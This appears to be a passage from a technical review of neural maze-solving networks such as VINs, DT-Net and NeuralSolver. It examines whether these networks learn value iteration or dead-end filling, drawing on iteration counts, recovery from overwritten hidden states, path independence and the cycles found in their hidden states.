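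On 15×15 mazes with moves in four directions, the GPPN produced shortest paths from 99.2% of squares, compared with 93.9% for the VIN. It also trained more reliably than the VIN, whose score often fluctuated during training and whose final score depended more on the random starting weights.

Lee and colleagues tested whether built-in value iteration helps most when there are few examples to learn from, and found the opposite. The GPPN led the VIN by 7.5 percentage points with 10,000 training mazes and by 2.6 points with 100,000. They suggest that the VIN's structure may not help it generalise, or that the difficulty of training it may outweigh the benefit.

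The GPPN also worked well with large kernels. With an 11×11 kernel, which reaches five squares in each direction, it found shortest paths from 93.0% of squares after five iterations. Five rounds of ordinary value iteration can carry information about the goal at most five moves, so the GPPN must cover several moves in each iteration, whatever algorithm it has learned.

### Deeper planners for longer routes

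The original VIN needs many repetitions to plan long routes, which makes it hard to train. *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation* (2017) called it impractical for long routes and used a hierarchy instead, planning first on a coarse map and then passing the values to finer ones.

In *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested VINs on 15×15 mazes with routes of up to 30 steps. VINs with 40 layers, each performing one round of value iteration, succeeded more than 99% of the time, but those with 100 layers succeeded less than 1% of the time. Extra rounds bring exact value iteration closer to the right answer, so this failure must come from training. The error signal has to travel back through every layer, and it can fade to nothing or grow out of control.

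The highway VIN groups its layers into blocks. Each block starts with an ordinary backup and continues with several steps that follow random moves during training. A filter gate replaces any result lower than the ordinary backup, which stops bad random moves from lowering the values. An aggregate gate then takes a weighted average of the results from different depths, which lets the error signal skip many layers. On 25×25 mazes with routes of 130 to 230 steps, a 300-layer highway VIN reached the goal 90.1% of the time, while a 60-layer VIN did so 7.9% of the time.

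Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, returned to the problem of the fixed kernel. Their network, DT-VIN, computes a separate kernel for each square from the 3×3 patch of the maze around it, so the kernel can represent which moves the walls allow. Because the rule for computing kernels is the same everywhere, it needs only 324 weights, compared with 36 for a fixed kernel with four moves.

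Two other changes made it possible to train 5,000 layers. The first is a softmax, a function that makes the weights in each kernel positive and gives them a fixed sum. Without it, training failed on every task because the numbers overflowed. The second is an additional training signal. If a maze's shortest path has 200 steps, the training program checks the chosen move at every tenth layer from layer 200 onward, so errors do not have to travel back from layer 5,000. This requires knowing the path length during training, but not when the network solves a new maze.

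The following table gives success rates in per cent. A run succeeded if the agent reached the goal in no more moves than the maze has squares, even if it took a detour.

| Maze size and shortest path | VIN | GPPN | Highway VIN | DT-VIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35×35, 1–100 steps | 68.4 | 95.7 | 90.7 | 100.0 |
| 35×35, 100–200 steps | 0.0 | 0.4 | 65.5 | 99.99 |
| 35×35, 200–300 steps | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.4 | 99.8 |
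| 100×100, 1–600 steps | 45.1 | 75.7 | 69.1 | 99.98 |
| 100×100, 600–1,200 steps | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.6 |
| 100×100, 1,200–1,800 steps | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |

On the large mazes, the older networks did best with 600 layers, which helps explain why they scored zero on routes longer than 600 steps. DT-VIN's routes were nearly always the shortest possible, whereas the highway VIN often reached the goal by a longer route.

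These appear to be the longest routes solved by any planner in this family. The conference version of the DT-VIN paper, Wang et al. (2025), adds tests on continuous control and on navigation for a lunar rover. *Information-Based Value Iteration Networks for Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes a newer design for settings where the agent cannot see everything it needs to know. This design departs from a plain Bellman backup by giving extra weight to reducing uncertainty before pursuing the reward.

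DT-VIN probably avoids the fading values that would hamper a discounted planner on routes this long. Its update has no separate discount, so if the kernel weights for each move add up to 1, the effective discount is 1. The update is then no longer guaranteed to have a single fixed point, though adding the same amount to every value would not change which move looks best.

### Whether the learned maps contain true values

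Imitation training scores a planner on its moves, so it does not push the value map towards the true values. The hand-set VIN above would get a perfect score in the small maze with values more than five times too large. Success rates are therefore weak evidence that the values are correct, and very few studies compare learned values with exact ones.

Tamar and colleagues plotted the reward and value maps from a trained VIN for one example. The learned reward was strongly negative on obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere. The value map peaked at the goal and sloped down around the obstacles, as a correct value map should, though any quantity that falls with distance from the goal would look similar. Wang, Li and colleagues also compared maps by eye and found that the highway VIN had larger values far from the goal than the VIN did. This suggests that the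 highway VIN's signal travelled further, but not that its values were accurate.

Ishida and Henriques checked more specifically whether a VIN trained on 4,000 mazes scored every possible move from each square above every move into a wall. The VIN failed on 24.6% of squares. They also found false peaks, where a square other than the goal had a higher value than its surroundings and the agent got stuck. True values have no false peaks in a maze with a single reward at the goal and a discount below 1, because each open square gets its value from a neighbour with a higher one, or from the goal itself.

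The false peaks are clearer evidence than the 24.6%. An agent takes only its top-scoring move, so a move into a wall can outrank a bad move without causing a collision. The test also depends on how the maze treats collisions. If bumping into a wall leaves the traveller in place, doing so at A2 is worth 0.9 × 0.729, or 0.656, while walking back to A1 is worth only 0.590, so even exact values would fail the test. The test makes sense only if collisions count as failures, as they do in Ishida and Henriques's own planner, CALVIN. CALVIN learns which moves are possible on each square and failed the same test on only 1.6% of squares. It reached the goal in 99.0% of new mazes, against 75.6% for the VIN.

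Imitation may also leave the values of unused moves poorly constrained. *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity* (2022), which uses MVProp-style planning for an instruction-following agent, reports overestimated values for moves the agent did not choose.

Lee and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison with the algorithm. They ran exact value iteration for 20 rounds on 15×15 mazes and compared its moves with those of trained networks that also had 20 iterations. They tested one set of rules in which the agent moves in four directions and another in which it can only move forward or turn, with each turn counting as a move. They also included Hyper-VIN, a VIN that computes a separate kernel for every square, as DT-VIN later did. The table shows the percentage of squares from which each planner produced a shortest path.

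| Planner, with 20 iterations | Four directions | Forward and turns |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value iteration | 94.2 | 85.1 |
| VIN | 85.8 | 97.8 |
| Hyper-VIN | 75.1 | 77.6 |
| GPPN | 98.9 | 98.1 |

Exact value iteration misses some squares, presumably because they are more than 20 moves from the goal. It misses more under the second set of rules, where turns make routes longer. The VIN beat it by 12.7 points under those rules with the same number of iterations, so the VIN cannot simply have been reproducing the exact algorithm's values at each iteration. It may have done better by handling a turn and a forward step in the same iteration. Lee and colleagues examined the VIN's weights and rewards but could not work out why it did so well.

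With the right weights, Hyper-VIN could perform value iteration exactly, so it could have matched the 94.2% in the first column. After training, it scored 19 points lower, with large differences between runs. A network that can represent value iteration therefore won't necessarily learn it. DT-VIN's near-perfect scores show that better training can make a similar design work, but those scores measure its routes rather than its values.

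Tamar and colleagues designed the VIN to perform value iteration on an imaginary problem defined by its learned rewards and kernels. They assumed only that the solution would be useful, not that the problem would match the real maze. But the learned kernels need not describe any decision problem, because, as Wang and colleagues note, nothing forces the weights to be probabilities or to add up to 1. If a weight is negative, raising the value of a neighbouring square can lower the value of the current one, which cannot happen in a Bellman backup. The design is flexible enough that *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) used a VIN as a trainable model of how people plan, including their systematic mistakes.

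Such a network can still converge to the same value map from every starting point. The contraction argument for value iteration holds if the absolute values of the value-kernel weights add up to at most 0.9 in every channel, even when some weights are negative. For example, a network with weights of 0.5 and −0.4 on two neighbouring squares would converge to a single value map, although its update is not a Bellman backup.

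## Whether the number of iterations grows with the length of the path

DT-Net and similar maze solvers have no built-in planner, so researchers must infer from their behavior how they find the path. In one simple experiment, researchers change the number of iterations and count how many mazes the network solves. If the network sends a signal along the corridors, longer paths should need more iterations.

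### Extra iterations on larger mazes

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 squares and tested them on 10,000 mazes of 13×13. A maze counted as solved only if every pixel was right. With 20 iterations, the same number as in training, the networks solved about half of the larger mazes. Five more iterations raised this to over 70% without any change to the weights. At an equal depth of 44 layers, ordinary deep networks, which cannot run for longer, solved 22.5% of the larger mazes, compared with 29.7% for recurrent networks.

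Schwarzschild and colleagues also spread the nine weights of each kernel over a wider area, so that signals travel further per layer. In recurrent networks with 36 layers, this raised accuracy from 23.0% to 50.5%. Signals could already cross the picture in a straight line at that depth, so the wider kernels may have helped by speeding up signals that follow winding corridors. The evidence for this is weak, because accuracy rose and fell irregularly with depth and wider kernels also respond to different patterns.

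These early networks got worse if they ran for too long. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) made two changes to prevent this, producing DT-Net.

The first change, input recall, gives the network the maze again at every iteration. One convolution combines the picture of the maze with the 128 channels from the previous iteration, and four more convolutions complete the iteration. Another convolution comes before the first iteration, and three after the last turn the channels into a drawing of the path. A run of *m* iterations therefore has 5*m* + 4 convolutions in sequence.

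The second change is progressive training. For each batch of 9×9 mazes, the training program does the following:

1. It picks a random number *n* from 0 to 29, and a random number *k* from 1 to 30 − *n*.
2. It runs the network for *n* iterations and treats the resulting activations as a fixed starting point, so these iterations do not affect the weight adjustments.
3. It runs *k* more iterations and measures the error in the drawn path.
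4. It starts again from the beginning, runs all 30 iterations and measures the error at the end.
5. It adjusts the weights to reduce a weighted sum of the two errors, with a weight of 0.01 on the error from step 3 and 0.99 on the error from step 4.

The random starting points discourage rules that work only at a particular iteration, such as the fifth, so the network has to learn an update that improves a partial answer at any stage. But nothing in the procedure requires longer paths to take more iterations. The longest possible path in a 9×9 maze has 48 steps, and 30 iterations are more than enough for a signal to travel that far.

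DT-Net solved 97.3% of 59×59 mazes. Networks with recall but without progressive training solved 82.7%, and networks without recall solved 0%. These averages exclude networks that failed to reach 99% accuracy on their training mazes, as about one in five of those with recall did. *NeuralSolver* (Esteves, Vasco and Melo, 2024) reports an average of 91.1% over ten training runs of DT-Net, with a standard deviation of 27.4 points. Those numbers would result if nine runs solved nearly every maze and one solved little more than a tenth of them.

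With 2,000 iterations, DT-Net solved 74 out of 100 mazes of size 201×201. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven. Too few iterations probably did not cause these failures, because a wave that stopped too early would usually leave a long stretch of the path unmarked.

Bansal and colleagues also show one solved maze of 801×801 squares. They report 20,000 iterations for it in the text and 10,000 in a caption, but in both places they give the total depth as 100,004 convolutional layers. The larger number must be right, since 5 × 20,000 + 4 = 100,004.

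Whether a network can use extra iterations depends on how it was trained. In a preliminary experiment, Bansal and colleagues penalised slow solutions by giving errors at later iterations more weight. The resulting networks solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 ones.

Extra iterations also help to show whether a network fails because it needs more time or because its learned rule gives the wrong answer. Knutson and colleagues found that 3,000 iterations gave DT-Net enough time to solve all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99×99. It often failed on mazes with loops, and running it for more than 30 iterations made no difference, because its learned rule gave the wrong answer on those mazes.

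### How far a signal can travel

A 3×3 convolution carries information one pixel in each direction, so a signal in DT-Net crosses at most five pixels per iteration. The four convolutions before and after the iterations add four pixels in total. Esteves and colleagues explain that each square of these mazes is two pixels wide and that a three-pixel border surrounds the maze, so a 59×59 maze becomes an image of 124×124 pixels.

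The opposite edges of a 59×59 maze are 117 pixels apart. Subtracting four and dividing by five gives 22.6, so nothing on one edge can affect the answer on the other in fewer than 23 iterations. Following the corridors can take much longer. The longest possible path visits all 30×30 rooms in 899 moves of four pixels each, for a total of 3,596 pixels, or 719 iterations at the maximum speed of five pixels per iteration.

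| Maze | Iterations run | Minimum to cross in a straight line | Minimum to follow the longest possible path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59×59 | 984 (at peak accuracy) | 23 | 719 |
| 201×201 | 2,000 | 80 | 8,160 |
| 801×801 | 20,000 | 320 | 128,640 |

The last column assumes that the signal stays in the middle of the corridor. Convolutions also reach diagonally, so the signal can cut across corners, which could save up to about half the iterations on a path that turns constantly.

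The iteration counts are 25 to 63 times the straight-line minimum, which leaves plenty of time for a wave that follows the corridors. On the 59×59 mazes, 984 iterations are enough for a signal to follow any path. On the 201×201 mazes, 2,000 iterations are enough for about 5,000 squares of straight corridor, so the wave would have had time unless the paths were longer than that. The counts do not show that the network used such a wave. Bansal and colleagues chose the number of iterations for the two largest sizes, and the mazes may have needed far fewer.

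The iteration with the highest accuracy is also a poor estimate of how long a typical maze takes. Accuracy keeps rising until the slowest mazes are solved, and once it levels off, chance largely decides which iteration scores highest. On 13×13 mazes, DT-Net's accuracy peaked at iteration 70, but the average maze took only 22.1 iterations. The straight-line minimum for that size is 5 iterations, and the longest possible path needs 38. The average is therefore plausible for a wave travelling along the corridors, but other local algorithms could take just as long.

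Esteves and colleagues' own network, NeuralSolver, has one convolution per iteration instead of five and needs about five times as many iterations, as one would expect if the speed of the signal limits the network.

NeuralSolver also allows a stricter check. Over ten training runs, it averaged 100.00% accuracy on 10,000 mazes of 59×59 squares, with at most 1,000 iterations per maze. In 1,000 iterations, a signal can travel about 500 squares along a straight corridor, or about 1,000 if it cuts every corner. The longest possible path has 1,798 steps. If NeuralSolver solved any maze with a path longer than about 1,000 steps, it could not have done so by sending a signal along the corridors from the goal to the start. The mazes come from a public dataset, so measuring their paths would show whether it solved any that long.

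### Path length and branch depth

As the first section showed, a wave from the goal takes longer when the path is longer, and dead-end filling takes longer when the side branches are deeper. A branch's depth is the distance from the path to the branch's farthest tip. Any part of the corridor that continues past the goal also counts as a branch.

The following table shows what happens in the small maze if the path (A1 to A6), the only branch (B1 to B3) or both become twenty squares longer.

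| Maze | Rounds until a wave from the goal reaches the start | Rounds until dead-end filling finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 |
| Path 20 squares longer | 25 | 3 |
| Branch 20 squares longer | 5 | 23 |
| Both 20 squares longer | 25 | 23 |

Comparing small mazes with large ones is like comparing the first row with the last, because larger mazes tend to have both longer paths and deeper branches. Both algorithms therefore need more iterations on larger mazes, so we can't tell from DT-Net's success on large mazes which algorithm it uses, although Knutson and colleagues found that its answers nearly always match those of dead-end filling.

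A better test would fix the maze size and vary path length and branch depth independently. The differences would have to be large, because at DT-Net's top speed, twenty extra squares of straight corridor take only eight more iterations.

A wave and dead-end filling would need very different numbers of iterations in two extreme 59×59 mazes. In the first, a single corridor folds back and forth through the whole grid, with the start at one end and the goal at the other. A wave would need about 700 iterations to travel the corridor, while dead-end filling would have nothing to remove. If DT-Net drew this path in 100 iterations, it could not be sending a wave along the corridor. In the second maze, the start and goal are a few squares apart, and one long branch folds through the rest of the grid. Here the wave would arrive within a few iterations, and dead-end filling would need about 700.

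Neither maze looks much like the training examples, so a failure on them could have other causes. Ordinary random mazes of one size would be safer, and they already separate the predictions to some extent. A loop-free 59×59 maze always has 1,799 open squares, each either on the path or in a branch, so a longer path leaves fewer squares for the branches. A wave should take longer on mazes with long paths, whereas dead-end filling should take about the same time or less.

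A maze that fills its grid cannot have both a short path and shallow branches, because some branch has to reach the far corners. An experimenter who wants both would have to leave part of the grid as solid wall.

The experimenter would also have to measure when the drawn path first becomes correct, rather than when the activations stop changing. Value iteration settles only after the wave has reached the tip of every branch, so its settling time also depends on the branches. If the branch in the small maze were twenty squares longer, the start would have its final value after round 5, but the tip of the branch would not have its final value until round 26.

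### Measurements on individual mazes

None of the maze studies described here ran this test, and most report only averages over many mazes. For example, *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare, 2024) trained a modified DT-Net on 17×17 mazes and plotted its average accuracy on 33×33 mazes at each iteration. Such a curve shows how many mazes the network has solved by a given iteration, but not whether those were the mazes with short paths or the ones with shallow branches.

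Bear and colleagues scaled the weights so that each iteration brings any two sets of activations closer together, as a discounted Bellman backup does for two tables of values. This weakens signals that travel long distances. They kept the shrinking factor only slightly below 1 because information from distant parts of the maze needs many iterations to build up. A signal that takes 100 iterations to arrive can keep up to 37% of its strength with a factor of 0.99, but at most 0.003% with a factor of 0.9.

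The closest thing to a measurement for each maze comes from research on human vision. In *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023) trained a recurrent convolutional network to decide whether a path connects two marked places in a maze, using mazes adapted from those of Bansal and colleagues. At each iteration, the network gives an answer and a measure of its uncertainty. The sum of this uncertainty over the whole run is larger when the network takes longer to decide.

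When the two places were connected, this number had a correlation of 0.84 with the length of the path between them, but only 0.39 with their straight-line distance. In pictures of the activations, activity spread along the corridors from both marked places. When the places were not connected, the number had a correlation of 0.56 with the average length of the two separate parts of the maze.

This is good evidence that the network's decision time depends on distance along the corridors. Dead-end filling could also solve the task, because it would leave a path if the two marked places were connected and only the places themselves if they were not. But its running time would depend on the branches, and the pictures show activity starting at the marked places, not at the dead ends.

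After accounting for path length, Goetschalckx and colleagues found no evidence that the number of junctions mattered, whether they counted only those on the path or all those in that part of the maze. Branch depth could still matter, since a maze with one junction can have a longer branch than a maze with ten. The result also may not apply to DT-Net. A network that only has to output yes or no can stop once the signal arrives, but DT-Net also has to separate the path from its branches.

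Esteves and colleagues trained a version of NeuralSolver to choose only the next move in a maze, then plotted which parts of its internal state had reached their final values at each iteration. The settled region started at the dead ends and spread inward. In one 35×35 maze, only the path between the player and the goal was still changing at iteration 90. This looks like dead-end filling, although the evidence comes from a few example mazes. In Goetschalckx and colleagues' network, a wave also moves through the corridors, but it starts at the marked places rather than the dead ends.

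## Whether the maze network settles on its answer as value iteration does

With a discount below 1, value iteration converges to the same table of values from any starting table. A maze network that works the same way should return to the same hidden state, the grid of activations that each iteration passes to the next, after researchers overwrite it. If the network never does, it is not running discounted value iteration across its whole hidden state. Returning to the same state doesn't prove that a network runs value iteration, because other ways of solving mazes also recover from such disturbances.

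### Overwriting the hidden state

Bansal and colleagues disturbed their networks in four ways on 13×13 mazes:

- They added random noise to the activations after the first iteration.
- They set all the activations to zero.
- They let the network run for 50 iterations, then replaced its activations with those from 50 iterations on a different maze.
- They let the network run for 50 iterations, then moved the end of the maze two steps closer to the start.

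The table shows the average number of iterations to a solution for the first three disturbances, with the share of mazes solved in brackets. The last row is for DT-Net.

| Network | Undisturbed | Noise | Zeros | Another maze's activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recall | 27.7 (87%) | (0%) | (0%) | (0%) |
| No recall, progressive training | 16.9 (95%) | (0%) | (0%) | (0%) |
| Recall | 23.5 (100%) | 35.7 (100%) | 35.0 (96%) | 33.9 (97%) |
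| Recall, progressive training | 22.1 (100%) | 25.1 (100%) | 22.5 (100%) | 28.8 (100%) |

Without recall, the hidden state holds the network's only copy of the maze. Setting it to zero erases the problem, and swapping in another maze's activations gives the network a different problem to solve. With recall, the network receives the maze again at every iteration, so it can begin again. DT-Net took about as long to solve a maze after zeroing as it did undisturbed, as one would expect if it simply started over. (Bansal and colleagues' main text places the zeroing after iteration 50, but their description of these figures places it at the first iteration.)

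Recall makes recovery possible but does not guarantee it, because a network could still learn a rule that leaves some wrong answers unchanged. Progressive training discourages such rules by making the network continue from partly finished states. Networks with recall but no progressive training recovered more slowly and failed on a few mazes.

DT-Net took longer to reach its answer when it started from another maze's activations than when it started from zeros. Value iteration behaves similarly in the small maze from the first section, where it needs 6 rounds starting from a table of zeros and 12 starting from a table of 2s. But any method that has to replace a wrong answer could show the same delay.

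When the end of the maze moved, the networks with recall solved the new problem in very few iterations. Bansal and colleagues also tried a similar change on strings of bits, where the network must report at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Flipping one bit changes the answer at every position from there on. The recovery time fell linearly for flips closer to the end of the string, which suggests the correction travels along the string at a constant speed.

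### Overthinking and path independence

Bansal and colleagues say a network is overthinking when it loses a correct answer by running for more iterations. Exact value iteration cannot overthink, because another backup leaves the final table unchanged. On 13×13 mazes, the accuracy of networks without recall peaked at about 86% near iteration 40 and then fell, while that of networks with recall stayed level. The activations of networks with recall also changed less with each iteration, even when the input was random noise.

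DT-Net's architecture does not guarantee this stability, so its ability to recover must have come from training. Bear and colleagues trained 30 networks of the same type on the bit-string task and found that most of the networks' convolutions could enlarge differences between hidden states. Each block also adds its input to the output of its layers, so even if the layers halve the gap between two states, the block can make the gap up to 1.5 times as large as it was. Bear and colleagues therefore used a weighted average instead of a sum in their own network to help ensure that it converges to one state.

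Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, call a network path independent if it ends in the same state, or the same repeating cycle of states, wherever it starts. For example, repeatedly replacing a number *x* with (*x* + 1)/2 approaches 1 from any starting number, whereas repeatedly adding 1 gives a result that depends on the starting number and the number of steps.

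To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues run a network on several mazes, then run it on each maze again, starting from another maze's final state. They compare the directions of each maze's two final states, treating the states as vectors. A score of 1 means the directions are identical. They also use an optimiser to search for starting states that lead the network as far as possible from its usual final state.

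On 13×13 mazes, one network scored 1.00 for path independence and solved every maze, even from the starting states the optimiser found. Another scored 0.32 and solved 87% of the mazes from its usual start, but none from the optimiser's starting states. The first network had trained with 32 iterations and the second with 8, so this comparison alone cannot show that path independence caused the better results.

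Across a larger set of networks, those with higher path-independence scores were more accurate on mazes bigger than the training mazes. The causal evidence comes from the bit-string task. Anil and colleagues retrained 12 networks, starting half of the examples from random noise instead of zeros, and both path independence and accuracy on longer strings improved. Penalising the networks for reaching similar final states from different starts reduced both.

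A network can be path independent and still give wrong answers, as a network that always ends with a blank picture trivially does. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) reports a less trivial case in a recurrent Sudoku solver, where a setting controls how strongly the puzzle influences each iteration. At the trained setting of 0.47, the network reached a stable state on 91% of puzzles. Above 0.7, it converged within a few steps to the same state from every start, but that state no longer solved the puzzle.

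### Cycles instead of fixed points

Bansal and colleagues took the shrinking changes in the activations as a sign that their networks converge to a fixed point. Knutson and colleagues examined the hidden states much later, from iterations 3,001 to 3,400. Each state is a long list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space, so each maze produces a cloud of 400 points.

They used topological data analysis to find the shape of the cloud. The method in effect places a small ball around every point and grows the balls. Nearby balls merge into clumps, and a ring of balls encloses a hole. The analysis counts the clumps and holes that persist over a wide range of ball sizes. One clump without a hole means that the network has reached a fixed point, while two clumps without holes mean that it alternates between two states. Two clumps with a hole in each mean that it jumps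 back and forth between two loops.

The table shows how often each pattern occurred in DT-Net, with 100 mazes of each size.

| Maze size | Fixed point | Two alternating states | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 15 | 79 | 6 |
| 19×19 | 0 | 88 | 12 |
| 29×29 | 0 | 95 | 5 |
| 39×39 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 49×49 | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| 59×59 | 0 | 98 | 2 |

PI-Net, the maze solver from Anil and colleagues, reached a fixed point on every maze, while DT-Net mostly alternated between two states. Knutson and colleagues found no relation between these patterns and accuracy. DT-Net solved all its test mazes, and PI-Net failed on some of the 69×69 mazes. DT-Net's answer can stay the same because its final layers produce the same path from both states, but a program that waited for its activations to stop changing would never stop.

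PI-Net's fixed points, the states its block would leave unchanged, are weaker evidence of a resemblance to value iteration than they seem. Value iteration works by plain repetition, whereas PI-Net searches for a fixed point with Broyden's method, a general procedure for solving equations. The search depends heavily on how many earlier steps the method can use. With a limit of 40, PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze, so Knutson and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000. Anil and colleagues report that networks trained with Broyden's method often struggle to find a fixed point by plain repetition.

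DT-Net applies the same update repeatedly, and its alternation between two states rules out discounted value iteration across the whole hidden state. Each discounted backup must shrink the gap between two different value tables, so it cannot turn table X into table Y and then Y back into X, which would leave the gap unchanged. But the analysis treats all 128 of DT-Net's channels together, so some channels could hold a steady map of values while others alternate. In a related network, Anil and colleagues found that the differences between states in a cycle were only 0.5% to 1.5% of the states' overall size.

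A simple wave can also alternate between two patterns. Suppose a square switches on whenever a neighbour was on in the previous round, and otherwise switches off. If only A1 starts on, the wave reaches every square of the small maze by round 5. From then on, A1, A3, A5 and B2 are on in even rounds, and the other five squares are on in odd rounds. Ringel and de Bem's trained networks produced a similar checkerboard wave, but nobody has shown that this explains DT-Net's cycles.

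*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) studied alternation in recurrent puzzle solvers that are not convolutional. In one of them, the hidden state flips back and forth as it approaches the solution. Removing this alternation once, close to the solution, made the rest of the state settle sooner and left the answer unchanged. Suppressing it before the answer had stabilised reduced accuracy, so the alternation can be part of the computation.

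In Park and Rusch's analysis, a slowly fading alternation delays the rest of the state. An alternation that shrinks by 1% per iteration takes about 460 iterations to fall to a hundredth of its original size. At that rate, it would have practically vanished after 3,000 iterations, but DT-Net was still alternating.

### Freezing each pixel when its answer appears

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, tested whether DT-Net's computation at a pixel is finished once the answer there is correct. They used the released network, which solved all 32 of their 9×9 mazes at every iteration from 25 to 120.

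They first ran each maze normally and recorded the last iteration at which each pixel's prediction changed, which was iteration 6.2 on average. They then ran the maze again and froze each pixel at its recorded iteration by saving its hidden state and restoring it after every later iteration. Pixels not yet frozen continued to update. In other runs, they froze each pixel one, two or four iterations later. As a control, they stored each pixel's prediction outside the network and left the hidden state alone.

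The table shows how many of 32 mazes were correct at iteration 120.

| Intervention | 9×9 | 33×33 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 19 |
| Store the predictions only | 32 | 19 |
| Freeze each pixel when its answer appears | 0 | 0 |
| Freeze one iteration later | 3 | 0 |
| Freeze two iterations later | 28 | 2 |
| Freeze four iterations later | 32 | 18 |
| Freeze all pixels at iteration 30 | 32 | 0 |

The predictions were already correct when Zhou and colleagues froze the pixels, since storing those predictions solved every 9×9 maze. The hidden states, however, still needed to change. Other pixels apparently depend on updates that a pixel's state receives after its own answer has appeared. DT-Net can repair a single disturbance in later iterations, but freezing prevents those corrections.

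Part of the failure may come from the network's final layers, which combine neighbouring pixels, so a frozen pixel's prediction can still change. This happened to 2.9% of pixels frozen immediately and 0.3% of those frozen four iterations later, and one wrong pixel is enough to fail a maze. The experiment used only one trained network.

Value iteration can fail this test too. Suppose every square of the small maze except the goal starts at 2. A1 has only one neighbour, so its best move is correct from the beginning, but its value after the first round is 1.8 instead of 0.6561. If A1 is frozen at 1.8, the squares from A2 to A5 all end up pointing towards A1, away from the goal. A square's best move can therefore be correct long before its value is accurate enough for other squares to use.

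With the four-iteration delay, DT-Net's pixels froze at different times, and the network still solved every 9×9 maze. It therefore does not need to keep alternating to preserve a finished path.

### Recovering without values

The recovery tests rule out some simple algorithms. A breadth-first search that labels each square once could never correct a wrong label. Ordinary dead-end filling never reopens a blocked square, so if it started with another maze's blocked squares, some of the correct path could stay blocked. DT-Net recovered from this kind of swap on essentially all the 13×13 mazes. Although its answers nearly always match those of dead-end filling, it cannot be using a version that blocks squares permanently.

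Dead-end filling can be made to correct itself. Each square stores a yes or no for every open neighbour, recording whether the start or the goal lies in that direction. In each round, the square writes yes if the neighbour is the start or the goal, or if the neighbour has a yes for any of its other neighbours. Otherwise it writes no. The path consists of the start, the goal and every square with a yes in two directions.

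In the small maze, B3 has no neighbours besides B2, so B2's record for B3 becomes "no" in the first round. B1's record for B2 becomes "no" in the second round, and A3's record for B1 in the third. All the records are correct within five rounds, whatever they contained at the start. The same rule recovers from any disturbance in any loop-free maze, as long as the network receives the maze again at every iteration. The rule reaches one fixed point, so extra iterations cannot make the answer worse, even though it stores no distances or values.

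Moving the goal could distinguish this rule from value iteration. If the goal moves from A6 to A4, only A5's record for A6 and A4's record for A5 change, whereas in value iteration the value of every square except A5 changes. Comparing DT-Net's activations before the move with those after it has adapted would be a better test than timing its recovery, because the best moves from A1, A2 and A3 remain correct while those squares' values are changing. The activations should differ across the whole maze if they represent values, but only near the goal if they represent yes-or-no records. DT-Net usually alternates between two states, so the comparison would need to include both states from before the move and both from after it.

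## Which maze algorithm the trained network's answers match

On a maze without loops, breadth-first search, value iteration and dead-end filling all find the same path, so a correct answer doesn't show which method the network used. To tell which algorithm a network resembles, researchers need to test it on mazes where the algorithms give different answers, or look at its intermediate answers. For DT-Net, both kinds of evidence suggest dead-end filling, but the network fails on some mazes that dead-end filling solves.

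### How the answer takes shape

DT-Net's last layers can give each pixel a "path" score and a "not path" score at any iteration. Plotting the first score minus the second shows how the answer develops. In a copy of DT-Net retrained on 9×9 mazes and run on one 33×33 maze, negative values appear first at the dead ends. They spread along the corridors and pass each junction only after negative values have arrived from all but one direction.

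The start and the goal have positive marks, which also spread. A simple rule roughly describes the pattern:

1. Mark the start and the goal positive, and all other dead ends negative.
2. Leave every other square unmarked until all but one of its neighbours have marks.
3. Then mark the square positive if any of those neighbours is positive, and negative otherwise.

In the small maze from the first section, A1 and A6 begin positive and B3 begins negative. The first round marks A2 and A5 positive and B2 negative, and the second marks A4 positive and B1 negative. A3 doesn't turn positive until the third round, because only one of its three neighbours has a mark after the first round.

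A negative mark means only that a square cannot be on the path, so the wave of these marks carries no value from the goal. B3 would get the same mark whether it was six squares from the goal or six hundred, while value iteration would give it very different numbers.

This rule cannot be the whole algorithm. If a short dead end continued past the goal, the goal's positive mark would spread into it and the network would wrongly draw it as part of the path. Plain dead-end filling avoids this because it spreads only negative marks. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes a recurrent convolutional network that seems to use plain dead-end filling, discarding at each step the squares that have only one neighbour left, apart from the start and the goal.

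An older network with a different design also seems to erase wrong branches. In *Deep learning long-range information in undirected graphs with wave networks*, Matlock, Datta and colleagues (2018) treat each pixel of a maze as a point connected to its neighbours. In each pass, information sweeps outward from the centre of the picture and back, crossing walls as well as corridors. The best version uses the same weights in every pass and makes more passes on larger pictures. After each pass, fewer squares off the path remain marked, until only the path is left.

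The network's sweep starts at the centre of the picture wherever the goal is, so it is not a wave through the maze. A single pass can carry information across the whole picture, so the erasure need not move inward from the dead ends one square at a time. Matlock and colleagues' pictures therefore show elimination, but not necessarily dead-end filling.

### Why the training mazes never require distances

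A maze without loops has only one route, so finding the shortest path doesn't require the usual comparison of routes. Yes-or-no records like those in the previous section are enough to find it, and the training error depends only on whether each pixel has the right colour.

If the network computed distances, it would still need another stage to pick out the path. Progressive training may also have slightly favoured dead-end filling, because a small part of the training error comes from shorter runs, which rewards fast methods.

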